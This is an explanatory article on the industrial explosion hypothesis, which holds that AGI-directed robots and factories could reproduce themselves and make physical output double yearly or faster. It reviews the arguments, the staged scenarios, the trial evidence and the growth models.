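# The industrial explosion hypothesis: robots that build robot factories

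## What the hypothesis claims and the background it needs

The industrial explosion hypothesis is the idea that physical production could grow many times faster than it does now once machines can do all the work of making more machines. Factories would make robots, machine tools, power equipment and computer chips. The robots would build new factories and work in them, and those factories would make more robots. Physical output now takes a few decades to double. With this loop running, it could double every year, or much faster in some versions of the hypothesis.

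An industrial explosion would be a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in physical output, in which machines make more machines without needing more human workers. The hypothesis assumes that the robots are directed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. It is a companion to the better-known idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research sets off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's cognitive ability. In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

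Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories in which some machines make parts for other machines, which make parts for still others, until the whole collection can reproduce everything in it. Many of these machines, such as excavators, cranes and arms bolted to a factory floor, would look nothing like a person. The common shorthand "self-replicating robots" is misleading because Davidson and Hadshar do not expect any single robot to build a copy of itself.

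### Why the loop does not run today

Machines already help to make other machines, but no factory can make a worker. Suppose a firm owns a plant with a hundred machines and a hundred operators, and spends its profits on an identical second plant. The firm needs a hundred more operators, whom it has to hire away from other employers. Once everyone who wants a job has one, a third plant either stands empty or takes operators from the first two, and each new machine adds less output than the one before.

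Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, treats the supply of human workers as the critical limit on physical production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is little point in building more, because nobody would be there to operate it. The independent researcher Carl Shulman described the same limit in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, saying that as factories multiply and each has fewer workers, another factory is worth less. His interviewer put human population growth at about 1% a year, far too slow to staff a fast expansion of industry.

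Machines have replaced workers for two centuries without setting off such a loop, which looks like evidence against the hypothesis. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human labour has so far always complemented machines, so the supply of workers eventually limits output however many machines are added. Partial automation raises this limit without removing it. Binder points out that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of people again.

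A loop that keeps going needs full automation, meaning that machines can do every task needed to produce physical goods, including more machines. Capital is the economists' word for produced things that are used to produce other things, and it includes machines, buildings, robots and computers. With full automation, capital would replace human workers, who have to be born and raised, in physical production, and growth in that production would depend on how fast the stock of capital can reproduce itself. Full automation in this sense covers mining, machining, construction and assembly. It doesn't require AI that can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, as Binder notes.

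### Growth rates, doubling times and what they measure

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. For growth that compounds continuously at a rate g per year, the doubling time is 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, the quantity doubles in 0.69/0.03, or about 23 years. At 69% a year, it doubles in one year. A continuous rate of 69% produces 100% growth over the year because the additions made early in the year also grow. Two papers that give rates of 69% and 100% may therefore be describing the same growth.

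| Rise over one year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The last column is the one to keep in mind. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise readers to ask first how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years, and only then to work out the growth rate that implies. Being twice as rich by then, which sounds like a lot, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Moll and Imas think most people would name far lower growth rates with this method.

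The hypothesis concerns physical output, such as tonnes of steel, numbers of machines and kilowatt-hours. Most economic forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces, which can diverge from physical output. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of American farming, which became far more productive but shrank to less than 1% of GDP because demand for food did not grow in proportion. Binder does not convert his results into GDP because, he argues, an industrial explosion would upend the prices the conversion relies on. A forecast of 5% GDP growth and a forecast of yearly doublings in machinery therefore do not strictly contradict each other. But the difference in measurement explains only part of the gap between them. Moll and Imas mention it, but most of their case is about automation and demand.

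### The chain of conditions

For the loop to run at speed, five things have to be true together:

1. AI can control machines about as well as people control their own hands and tools.
2. Machines can take over nearly the whole supply chain, from mines and power stations to chip plants and building sites.
3. Machines repay the cost of making them quickly.
4. Owners put much of the proceeds into more machines.
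5. Nothing else, such as energy, raw materials or the law, stops the expansion first.

Without robot control, the loop never starts, while a gap in the supply chain lets growth begin but caps it later, as in the case of the one task in twenty. Binder thinks AGI would bring this control almost automatically, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse list control as one of the two main barriers to capable robots, along with cost, and wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. But they expect an intelligence explosion to solve this, since control depends on better algorithms and larger AI systems.

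If robots were slow to earn back their price, the doubling time would be longer. Binder's example is a robot that costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, does the job of a person paid $30 an hour. It earns back its price in a thousand hours, or about six weeks. The economy would take longer to double because the robot needs a building, electricity, steel and tools, and all of those have to double as well. Binder's figure for the whole system is therefore about a year. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman made the same distinction between the financial return on a machine and the time equipment takes to physically reproduce itself.

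The more of its output an economy reinvests, the closer it gets to its maximum growth rate. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could copy themselves in two years if they did nothing else, but a quarter of them make other goods, so the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in roughly two and a half years. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats the condition more formally, defining automation as self-sustaining when the saving generated by physical capital and artificial labour covers the investment needed to continue it. On this definition, breakaway depends on saving and investment, and no particular level of technology guarantees it.

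The most open-ended condition is that no other limit stops the build-out first. Physical room seems ample at the start, since MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy use at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Binder grants that governments could still forbid the build-out, but he doubts that a ban could hold in every country when the countries that broke it would become vastly richer.

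Because all the conditions must hold, moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all of them holding at about one in three. These numbers are only an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption, since AI good enough to run a chip plant would probably be good enough to run a crane. But someone can find every condition plausible and still doubt the conclusion. A reader who posted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on an online forum made the related complaint that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

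In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder argues that the standard forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen, and that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. That seems hasty. Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that nothing in standard growth theory rules out yearly doublings. They still suggest 4–5% growth a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because faster growth would require firms across the whole economy to automate quickly, and someone to buy the output and invest to produce it. These are economic requirements, and they fall under the conditions on the supply chain and on reinvestment.

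### Weak, middle and strong versions

People use "explosive growth" to mean very different speeds. In the weak version, growth is several times faster than today. Moll and Imas collect examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of about 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more, which is at the upper edge of "weak". At 10–30% a year, output would double roughly every two and a half to seven years. A broad but incomplete wave of automation could produce such growth for a while, even without a closed loop.

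In the middle version, output doubles about once a year. This is Binder's central result for a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods, and Davidson and Hadshar's explosion starts at roughly the same rate. This version requires the whole chain to hold, but it needs no new physical technology beyond the robots and the AI that runs them.

In the strong version, output doubles in weeks or days. Davidson and Hadshar, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggest that growth could peak at this rate, and both pairs argue mainly from biology. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, yet in ideal conditions they can double their numbers in days. This is good evidence that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but much weaker evidence that anyone could design an industry that does so. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident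 than usual in its conclusions. Shulman estimates a doubling time of some months, which falls between the middle and strong versions.

The strong version could only describe a short burst of growth, at least on Earth. If humanity's energy use rose in step with output, a little over thirteen doublings would take it from 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the planet to 100%. That would take about three months at one doubling a week and thirteen years or so under the middle version, so none of these rates can continue indefinitely.

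### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a machine that builds machines like itself is much older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on it in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine in a stockroom of spare parts that would read instructions from a tape, assemble a copy of itself and give the copy its own tape. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, date the first publication to 1951 and a further account, in *Scientific American*, to 1955. Arthur Burks edited and completed von Neumann's book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which appeared after his death. According to the history *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful work as well as reproduce. An industrial explosion needs this too, because factories that could only copy themselves would be of no use to their owners. *Replicating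 systems concepts* (1982), a paper in NASA's archive, proposed a factory on the Moon that could build duplicates of itself, which could replicate in turn.

Economists reached the hypothesis through growth models. In September 1998, Robin Hanson circulated the first draft of a model with machine workers, which he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998). In the fuller version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

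In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman gave an early full account of the loop in its present form, including a scenario in which the car industry converts to robot production. He returned to the subject with 80,000 Hours in 2024. The phrase "industrial explosion" appears in two 2025 texts. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the explosion as one consequence of an intelligence explosion, while Davidson and Hadshar's note of 21 May is devoted to it and divides it into three stages. Binder's series followed in 2026. Part 1 computes the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* covers the transition from today's economy, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* covers production methods that no longer have to accommodate people. Binder's August essay presented the argument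 to a wider audience.

The recent authors have drawn on one another's work. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with one of their two methods for estimating the first doubling time. Binder built on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. Shulman has said that Davidson's earlier report on AI progress grew out of Shulman's own work. Their agreement on a doubling time of about a year or less is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Hanson's estimate of 18 months came from a separate model, but that model assumes that the price of computers keeps halving every two years.

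## Three stages: AI-directed workers, automated factories, nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up before robots can do most of the work. In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines replace those workers, so machines can build more machines without human labor. In the third, the machines shrink until they can build things out of molecules. Davidson and Hadshar present this as a rough scheme and add that people could choose to stop the expansion at any point.

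### People working under AI direction

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which needs little new hardware. A worker wears a phone, and an AI system follows the job through its camera and microphone and advises the worker on what to do next. With recordings from thousands of workers, the AI could also find better ways to run whole factories. On a large building project, it could track everyone at once and change the plan when one crew fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because it requires only better thinking, which AGI would supply. Many of the workers would be former office staff whose jobs AI had taken over.

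They put the total gain at about ten times today's physical output, which they get by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Evidence they give | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers perform like the best | US labourers earn $13–26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average | 2 |
| Ordinary firms run like the best | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | 3 |
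| Office workers move to manual jobs | No study cited | 2 |
| All three together | | 12, rounded to about 10 |

The factor of 2 for workers rests on studies of how much output varies between people doing the same job, mostly in manual work. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the mean. If output is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 740, produces 1.6 times the mean. Another study gives 1.9 times for such a worker. For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations, which gives 1.7 to 3.7 times the average across three papers. They stop there because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but could not quickly replace its old machines.

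David Manheim, a researcher whose objection a commenter raised under Forethought's note, thinks that assuming a bell curve presupposes the answer. If a few workers vastly outperform everyone else, bringing the rest up to their level would far more than double output. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually do find a bell curve, even with objective measures of output, and that lopsided distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work. Manheim had already conceded that most studies measure kinds of performance that leave little room for extremes. But Davidson and Hadshar's own appendix cites a study in which workers one, two and three standard deviations up are worth 2, 7 and 25 times the median in dollars. Todd is probably right about laying bricks or fitting pistons, though, because there is a limit to how many bricks a person can lay in an hour.

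Correcting for other problems would lower the estimate. A labourer who earns $26 an hour may live in a more expensive city or operate a better machine than one who earns $13, and advice would not close that gap. Studies within firms largely avoid this problem because colleagues tend to share a site and equipment, but the comparison between firms only crudely adjusts for it by stopping at two standard deviations. The best firms also tend to hire better workers, so multiplying 2 by 3 counts part of the same gain twice. When Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much AI control would speed up building new factories, they call the combined factor of 6 aggressive and use 2 to 4 instead.

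The extra workers may not exist either. A commenter on Forethought's note observed that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide. If three in four workers did manual jobs, moving everyone else into manual work would increase the manual workforce by only a third. The commenter added that metal smelters and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers would add little there, and without more steel a car factory cannot make ten times as many cars. The commenter thought a tenfold gain feasible only if factories switched to products worth far more per tonne, such as robots. That would be a tenfold gain in value rather than in physical output.

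The estimate could be too low for poor countries. Another commenter imagined a company in India that hires low-skilled workers at low wages and makes them highly productive with AI training. A co-author of the note agreed that the figure fits the United States better than poorer countries, but was unsure whether instruction alone could make workers as good as the best.

### What trials of AI guidance have measured

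*Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that research on AI assistance mostly covers desk work, but a few trials have tested it on manual work. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial in which twelve people made tea, prepared two simple snacks or applied a tourniquet. Each person did the same task once with no help, once with paper instructions and once with an AI guide in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays instructions on the wearer's view. The order varied, and on first attempts people succeeded 70% of the time with the AI, 29% with paper instructions and 20% with no help. They were slower with the AI, averaging 187 seconds against 144 with paper. Dividing time by success rate gives about 270 seconds per success with the AI and about 500 with paper, so successes per hour nearly doubled.

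That seems to match the factor of 2, but the result comes from beginners. After one round with the AI, people succeeded 67% of the time without help and at full speed, so much of the benefit seems to have come from learning the task. Someone who has fitted the same part for five years has less to learn, so the AI would probably help them less.

*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) compared a headset with the usual paper manual for handling instruments in a simulated knee replacement. Participants finished significantly faster with the headset and made about as many errors. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026), eight people assembled and disassembled a pneumatic piston under an overhead camera. The system tracked each person's hands and compared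 their path with an expert's. People moved more smoothly with full guidance, but the researchers detected no difference in completion time or in the number of failed steps. With only eight people, the study could have missed a modest gain, though it would probably have detected a doubling of speed.

A larger gain comes from a working factory, though more of it is due to robots than to guidance. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a station at a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory where one robot arm moves a camera over cooker hoods to look for defects and another tests their functions. The time to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. The defect detector was about 85% accurate, so the remaining operator still checks whatever it flags. The station is only partly automated, but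 the operator gets through more hoods because machines do most of the visual inspection.

The clearest evidence that AI can bring ordinary workers closer to the best comes from desk work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a field study in which access to AI raised the productivity of customer-service agents by 15%. The gain was 30% among less experienced agents, who began to work more like the top performers. All these systems fall far short of AGI, so AGI could have larger effects than these results show. But none of these trials shows experienced manual workers doubling their output, and none tests the largest factor in the estimate, the factor of 3 for better-run firms.

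A commenter on Forethought's note argued that even with AI instruction, people need time to build muscle memory, which is hard if AI keeps redesigning the process. The commenter also argued that repurposing existing machinery might be easier than directing people.

Even if the full tenfold gain is possible, it happens only once. One of the note's authors expected it to spread over years and then level off, because there are only so many people to direct. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Binder argues that AGI would probably know which robots to build, and that making them at scale would then take only a few years. On that schedule, robots might cut the gain short by starting to replace people before most firms had reorganised around AI direction. The main contribution of AI-directed workers might then be to build the robots, their role in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for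 the Intelligence Explosion*.

### Machines that reproduce as a group

Once people are working as efficiently as they can, further demand for physical work gives firms a reason to build machines that replace them. The potential savings are large. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that about half the income from production and construction in the United Kingdom goes to workers.

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over from human workers gradually. Early robots would be scarce, so their owners would use them where they gained the most, such as in making more robots. People would therefore keep the jobs in which they compare best with robots, even after robots had become better at most things. Eventually robots would beat the best human workers at every manual task. Davidson and Hadshar think this is feasible because human bodies are physical systems that already do these tasks, and evolution,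 a blind search, is unlikely to have reached the limit of what such systems can do. Some animals and specialised machines already outdo people at particular tasks.

Once machines run the robot factories and the plants that supply them with motors, steel and chips, the whole system can reproduce itself. Binder estimates that output could then double about once a year.

Full automation could begin before AI has made human workers as productive as it can. One commenter on Forethought's note expected the two stages to happen at the same time because existing factories are hard to convert. They depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which screw to tighten before starting an unreliable machine, and governments may want to protect the jobs in them. The commenter suggested that a state could build a fully automated supply chain from scratch in a special zone, while factories elsewhere continued to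 employ people.

Davidson and Hadshar think this stage would end when machines of ordinary size could no longer build things any faster. Speeding up further would then require smaller machines.

### Very small machines

Smaller machines can copy themselves faster because a machine takes in material through its surface, while the amount it needs to copy itself depends on its volume. A cube with sides of length L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so shrinking it tenfold gives each gram ten times as much surface. If each patch of surface takes in material at the same rate as before, the small cube takes in its own mass in a tenth of the time. Small parts also have less distance to cover, so an arm a thousandth as long makes a thousand times as many strokes per second if its tip moves at the same speed. Davidson and Hadshar cite bacteria, which reproduce much faster than large organisms.

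In a 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call the third stage atomically precise manufacturing. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes the engineering in detail. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift until they meet in the right way. Drexler proposed molecule-sized machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, so that nearly every atom ended up where the design called for it. Vast numbers of these machines, working in parallel, could build large objects, including more machines. Growth would slow again only when the machines ran short of energy or raw materials.

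Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself. But a cell makes only a narrow range of things, and a general-purpose factory of Drexler's kind is still a proposal. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed Drexler about whether it was feasible. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an essay in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, says that almost nobody is working out how hard such technologies would be to develop.

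Small size may also help less than the cube suggests. A commenter on Forethought's note pointed out that tiny machines in a heap block one another, so the heap sheds heat about as slowly as one large machine of the same shape. The commenter also estimated that an animal uses about 1 megajoule per kilogram to build its body from ready-made compounds in its food, while industry uses about 100 because it has to start from rock. One of the note's authors replied that plants make their own food and can still double in days, as duckweed does. The commenter answered that duckweed gets its materials from air and water, so it doesn't need to smelt them. Tiny carbon-based machines might therefore multiply quickly but be no use for making steel, since proteins would not survive the furnace.

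### Why industry would follow the intelligence explosion

AI research happens on computers, covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, and leaves behind code, documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from. Physical work is more varied, ranging from wiring a substation to gutting fish, and recording people doing it is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect AI to automate AI research well before it automates factories.

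They also expect the industrial explosion to run more slowly once it starts, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. But a commenter on Forethought's note found that the chart they cite for chips shows a doubling every four or five years since 2008, and one of the authors agreed. The range for robots comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, which estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with the 15–20% it had forecast. On these numbers, robots may be improving as fast as chips or faster, so the claim that they improve more slowly than AI depends on the gains in algorithms.

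The delay in making copies is a better argument. A company that has just trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it at once, but would need years to make millions of copies of a perfect humanoid robot. However, some machines that could use better AI already exist in large numbers. Another commenter gave the example of cars and drones, which could use a more capable AI as soon as one arrived.

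Some people expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, to skip the robot factories. Denain and Ho quote the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a fast-improving population of AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. A commenter on Forethought's note suspected that it would take only one laboratory and a few days. On this view, even crude nanotechnology that worked only in a vacuum or at the temperature of liquid nitrogen would suffice, because it could copy itself and try about a billion experiments at once.

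This disagreement is partly about how capable the AI is. Davidson and Hadshar assume a huge supply of AI workers as good as the best people but no better, while those who expect a shortcut usually have superintelligence in mind. One of the two acknowledged that nanotechnology or engineered organisms might arrive before the robots, and said the three-stage account did not rule out skipping a stage.

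If AI could design a molecular factory from known physics and existing data, it would need only a laboratory to build the first one. If the design took long rounds of trial and error, AI would need many more instruments and many more human workers and robots to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this second kind of research after AGI, in which people run many more experiments, perhaps under AI managers, until robots take over.

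Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but they doubt that enough brilliant researchers could then produce any given technology within a couple of years. They suggest imagining a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, and working out whether those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years. If they could, smarter AIs could too. The only public work of this kind that Denain and Ho could think of is Binder's design for a solar-power system, which starts from an economy that already has plenty of robot labour.

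## Growth theory when labour can be manufactured

Factory robots and molecular machines would change economic growth in the same basic way, because both would let firms build labour instead of hiring it. Most growth theory assumes that firms cannot expand the number of workers. Without that assumption, formulas that economists use to explain 3% annual growth can also produce an economy that doubles in size every year.

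These formulas are production functions, which give an economy's output for any combination of inputs. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Here Y is output per year, K is the capital stock, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is about 0.35, roughly the share of income that goes to capital owners.

### From scarce workers to robot workers

If firms double their capital while labour stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.35, or about 27%. The next doubling adds another 27% but takes twice as many new machines. After ten doublings, the economy has 1,024 times as much capital and only 11 times as much output.

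Machines also wear out, which eventually stops this kind of growth. Suppose an economy produces 0.6 units of output a year for each unit of capital, reinvests 30% of that output and loses 8% of its capital to wear (depreciation). Capital grows by 18% − 8% = 10% in the first year. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less output, until investment only replaces what wears out. In this example, growth stops once capital has risen 3.5-fold and output by 55%. Even if owners reinvested all output, it would only triple.

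Now suppose robots can do all the work. Doubling the capital stock can then include doubling the workforce, and output doubles too. The best mix puts 35% of capital into equipment and 65% into robots, however large the stock becomes. Labour drops out of the formula, which leaves Y = A·K, and economists call this the AK model. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, interpret A in this case as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. The growth rate is

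growth = s·(Y/K) − depreciation

where s is the share of output that owners reinvest. With the same numbers as before, an economy that reinvests everything grows at 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 a year and doubles in 1.3 years. If it reinvests 30%, it grows at 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 and doubles in 6.9 years. That is the same 10% as before, except that it no longer fades. The 0.6 is only an example. Binder's doubling time of about a year comes from industry data.

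Robots don't need to keep getting cheaper for this to happen. Trammell and Korinek show that as capital accumulates, wages rise until a robot of fixed price becomes worth building. In their model, wages reach that point once capital per worker exceeds a/(1−a), or 0.54, times the price of a robot that replaces one worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, which is about $424,000 per worker. On those figures, a machine that could fully replace an average worker would already be worth building at any price below roughly $790,000, if it lasted as long as other capital. The main obstacle today is therefore that nobody can build such a machine.

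Fast growth requires much cheaper robots than that. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by 30% a year, even with no new ideas, if an artificial worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the reinvestment rate. They estimate that computing hardware to match a human brain would cost $15,000, and at that price the required rate would be 20%. That estimate leaves out the body, and adding a $100,000 industrial robot for each worker raises the required rate to 83%. If the robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, the rate would be about 40%.

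### How easily machines replace people

The Cobb-Douglas function has a particular degree of substitution between machines and workers built into it. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity function, lets this vary:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by σ%. The table starts from one unit of each input and one unit of output, with a = 0.35, and adds capital while holding labour fixed.

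| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the capital | Output with 1,024 times the capital | With ever more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.54 | Output never passes 1.54 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.27 | 11.3 | Output keeps rising, but output per unit of capital falls towards zero |
| 2 | 1.31 | 140 | Output per unit of capital never falls below 12% of its first value |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below one, the scarce input limits output. If it is above one, output eventually grows in proportion to capital, as in the AK model, but lasting growth also requires machines to reproduce faster than they wear out. In the earlier example, 12% of 0.6 is about 0.07, less than the 0.08 lost to depreciation, so growth would eventually stop.

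Estimates of the current elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are mostly below one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, and Trammell and Korinek treat one as the upper limit. These estimates are based on machines that could not do most jobs, so they are weak evidence about more capable ones. They do imply that faster investment in ordinary machinery would not be enough for an industrial explosion, which would require machines that replace labour more readily than past ones did.

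The break in growth could be confined to the industries that make machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots fully replace people in producing capital, while consumer goods still require human labour, combined with capital in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption then grows at the rate of capital growth multiplied by capital's share in making consumer goods. With a share of 0.35, 10% annual growth in the machine stock would raise consumption by only 3.5% a year, so consumers could see fairly ordinary growth during a boom in physical production.

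### When robots can replace themselves

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) derives the condition under which robot production can continue without more workers. In the model, firms produce robot work using machines and a set of tasks that either people or robots can do. Robot production is self-replicating if one unit of robot work, put into making more robot work, would yield more than one unit when machines are so cheap that firms can use as many as they like. If it would yield less, each round is smaller than the last unless people make up the difference.

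In the worked example, machines and tasks have equal weight in robot production, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Given unlimited machines, one unit of task work yields two units of robot work. If a robot does a fraction ν of a person's work, one unit of robot work yields 2ν units, so robots can sustain their own growth only if ν exceeds one half. Robots that are 40% as productive as people yield 0.8 units and cannot sustain themselves, while robots that are 60% as productive yield 1.2.

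For a constant-elasticity function with weight α on machines, the general condition is ν > (1−α)^(σ/(1−σ)) when σ is below one. When σ is one or more, the condition always holds as long as robots can do every task, even if badly, because enough machinery can compensate for poor robots.

If the condition fails, people remain indispensable in making robots. Higher wages then make robots more expensive, which weakens the incentive to automate, and in the worked example growth eventually stops. If the condition holds, the price of robot work relative to the price of machines has an upper limit, however high wages go. Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person then grows without bound, even if technology never improves, as long as some households are patient enough to keep saving. This result allows for people still doing some work, such as performing live music or making pottery by hand,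 as long as the industries producing machines and robots can do without them.

Narrowly meeting the condition would not produce an explosion. In the worked example, the return on capital before depreciation is √(2ν) − 1 per period. That is about 10% if robots are 60% as productive as people (ν = 0.6) and 41% if they are equally productive (ν = 1). With depreciation of 8%, the economy with the less productive robots would barely grow.

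*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, looks for signs of an industrial explosion by measuring how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital rather than labour across its whole supply chain. If that share approached 100% for robots, making them would need almost no human work. Trammell and Korinek report that a check of the robot and computer supply chains, using data up to 2025, found little evidence of a coming growth explosion. They caution that a sudden breakthrough in automated research might give almost no warning in the statistics. A physical loop should give more warning, because many human-staffed suppliers would have to automate before the share got close to 100%.

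### Hanson's model

Hanson's older model, the source of the 18-month doubling time, has three inputs besides technology: labour, computers, and all other capital. Machine intelligence is a kind of computer that can stand in for human labour. Steady growth in the model is

(technology growth + labour's share × population growth + computers' share × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − other capital's share − computers' share)

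Hanson gives labour 0.25 of income, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Adding the contributions of technology, population and computers, then dividing by the share of income that goes to neither computers nor other capital, gives (0.010 + 0.004 + 0.007)/0.48, or 4.3% growth. When machines take over human jobs, labour's share moves to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. Growth becomes (0.010 + 0.094)/0.23, or 45%, and output doubles every 18 months. If jobs that only people can do kept a share of 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

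Nearly all of the jump comes from the falling price of computers. If that price halved every four years, the same formula would give 25% growth. If it stayed constant, growth would be 4.3% again, even with every job automated. This makes the model a poor guide to the speed of an industrial explosion, since a robot's motors, gears and steel have never fallen in price as fast as computer chips. However, the model is cautious about returns to scale. Hanson's shares add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Unlike in the AK model, fast growth does not depend on an exact balance of returns.

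### More workers, more ideas

In the AK model, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates only if the machines improve as they multiply, and Erdil and Besiroglu explain how that could happen. AI workers can do research as well as production, so a bigger economy can pay for more research, which makes the economy bigger still. They write the growth of technology as

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is spending on research. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra progress comes from extra research. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling research eventually raises technology by 2^0.32, or 25%.

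Suppose output doubles and owners use it to double both capital and research. If doubling capital alone would double output, the better technology from the extra research raises the multiple to 2.5. Output then grows by a larger factor than capital and research did, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth accelerates whenever λ/φ and the exponent on capital (which here includes robots and AI workers) add up to more than one. With λ/φ at 0.32, the capital exponent has to exceed only 0.68, so growth can accelerate even with some diminishing returns to capital.

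Automating research alone would probably not be enough for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek use a similar estimate, one third, for the case where AI does all research but people still make the goods. In the long run, technology would then grow at half the rate of population growth instead of a third. The prospects are better in a few fields. Chip efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the number of chip researchers has grown, and software efficiency has also improved faster than its workforce has grown. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link such fields in a network where progress in one helps the others. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads for infinity. In *Past Automation and Future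 A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect a much slower acceleration because the tasks that machines do badly hold back the rest.

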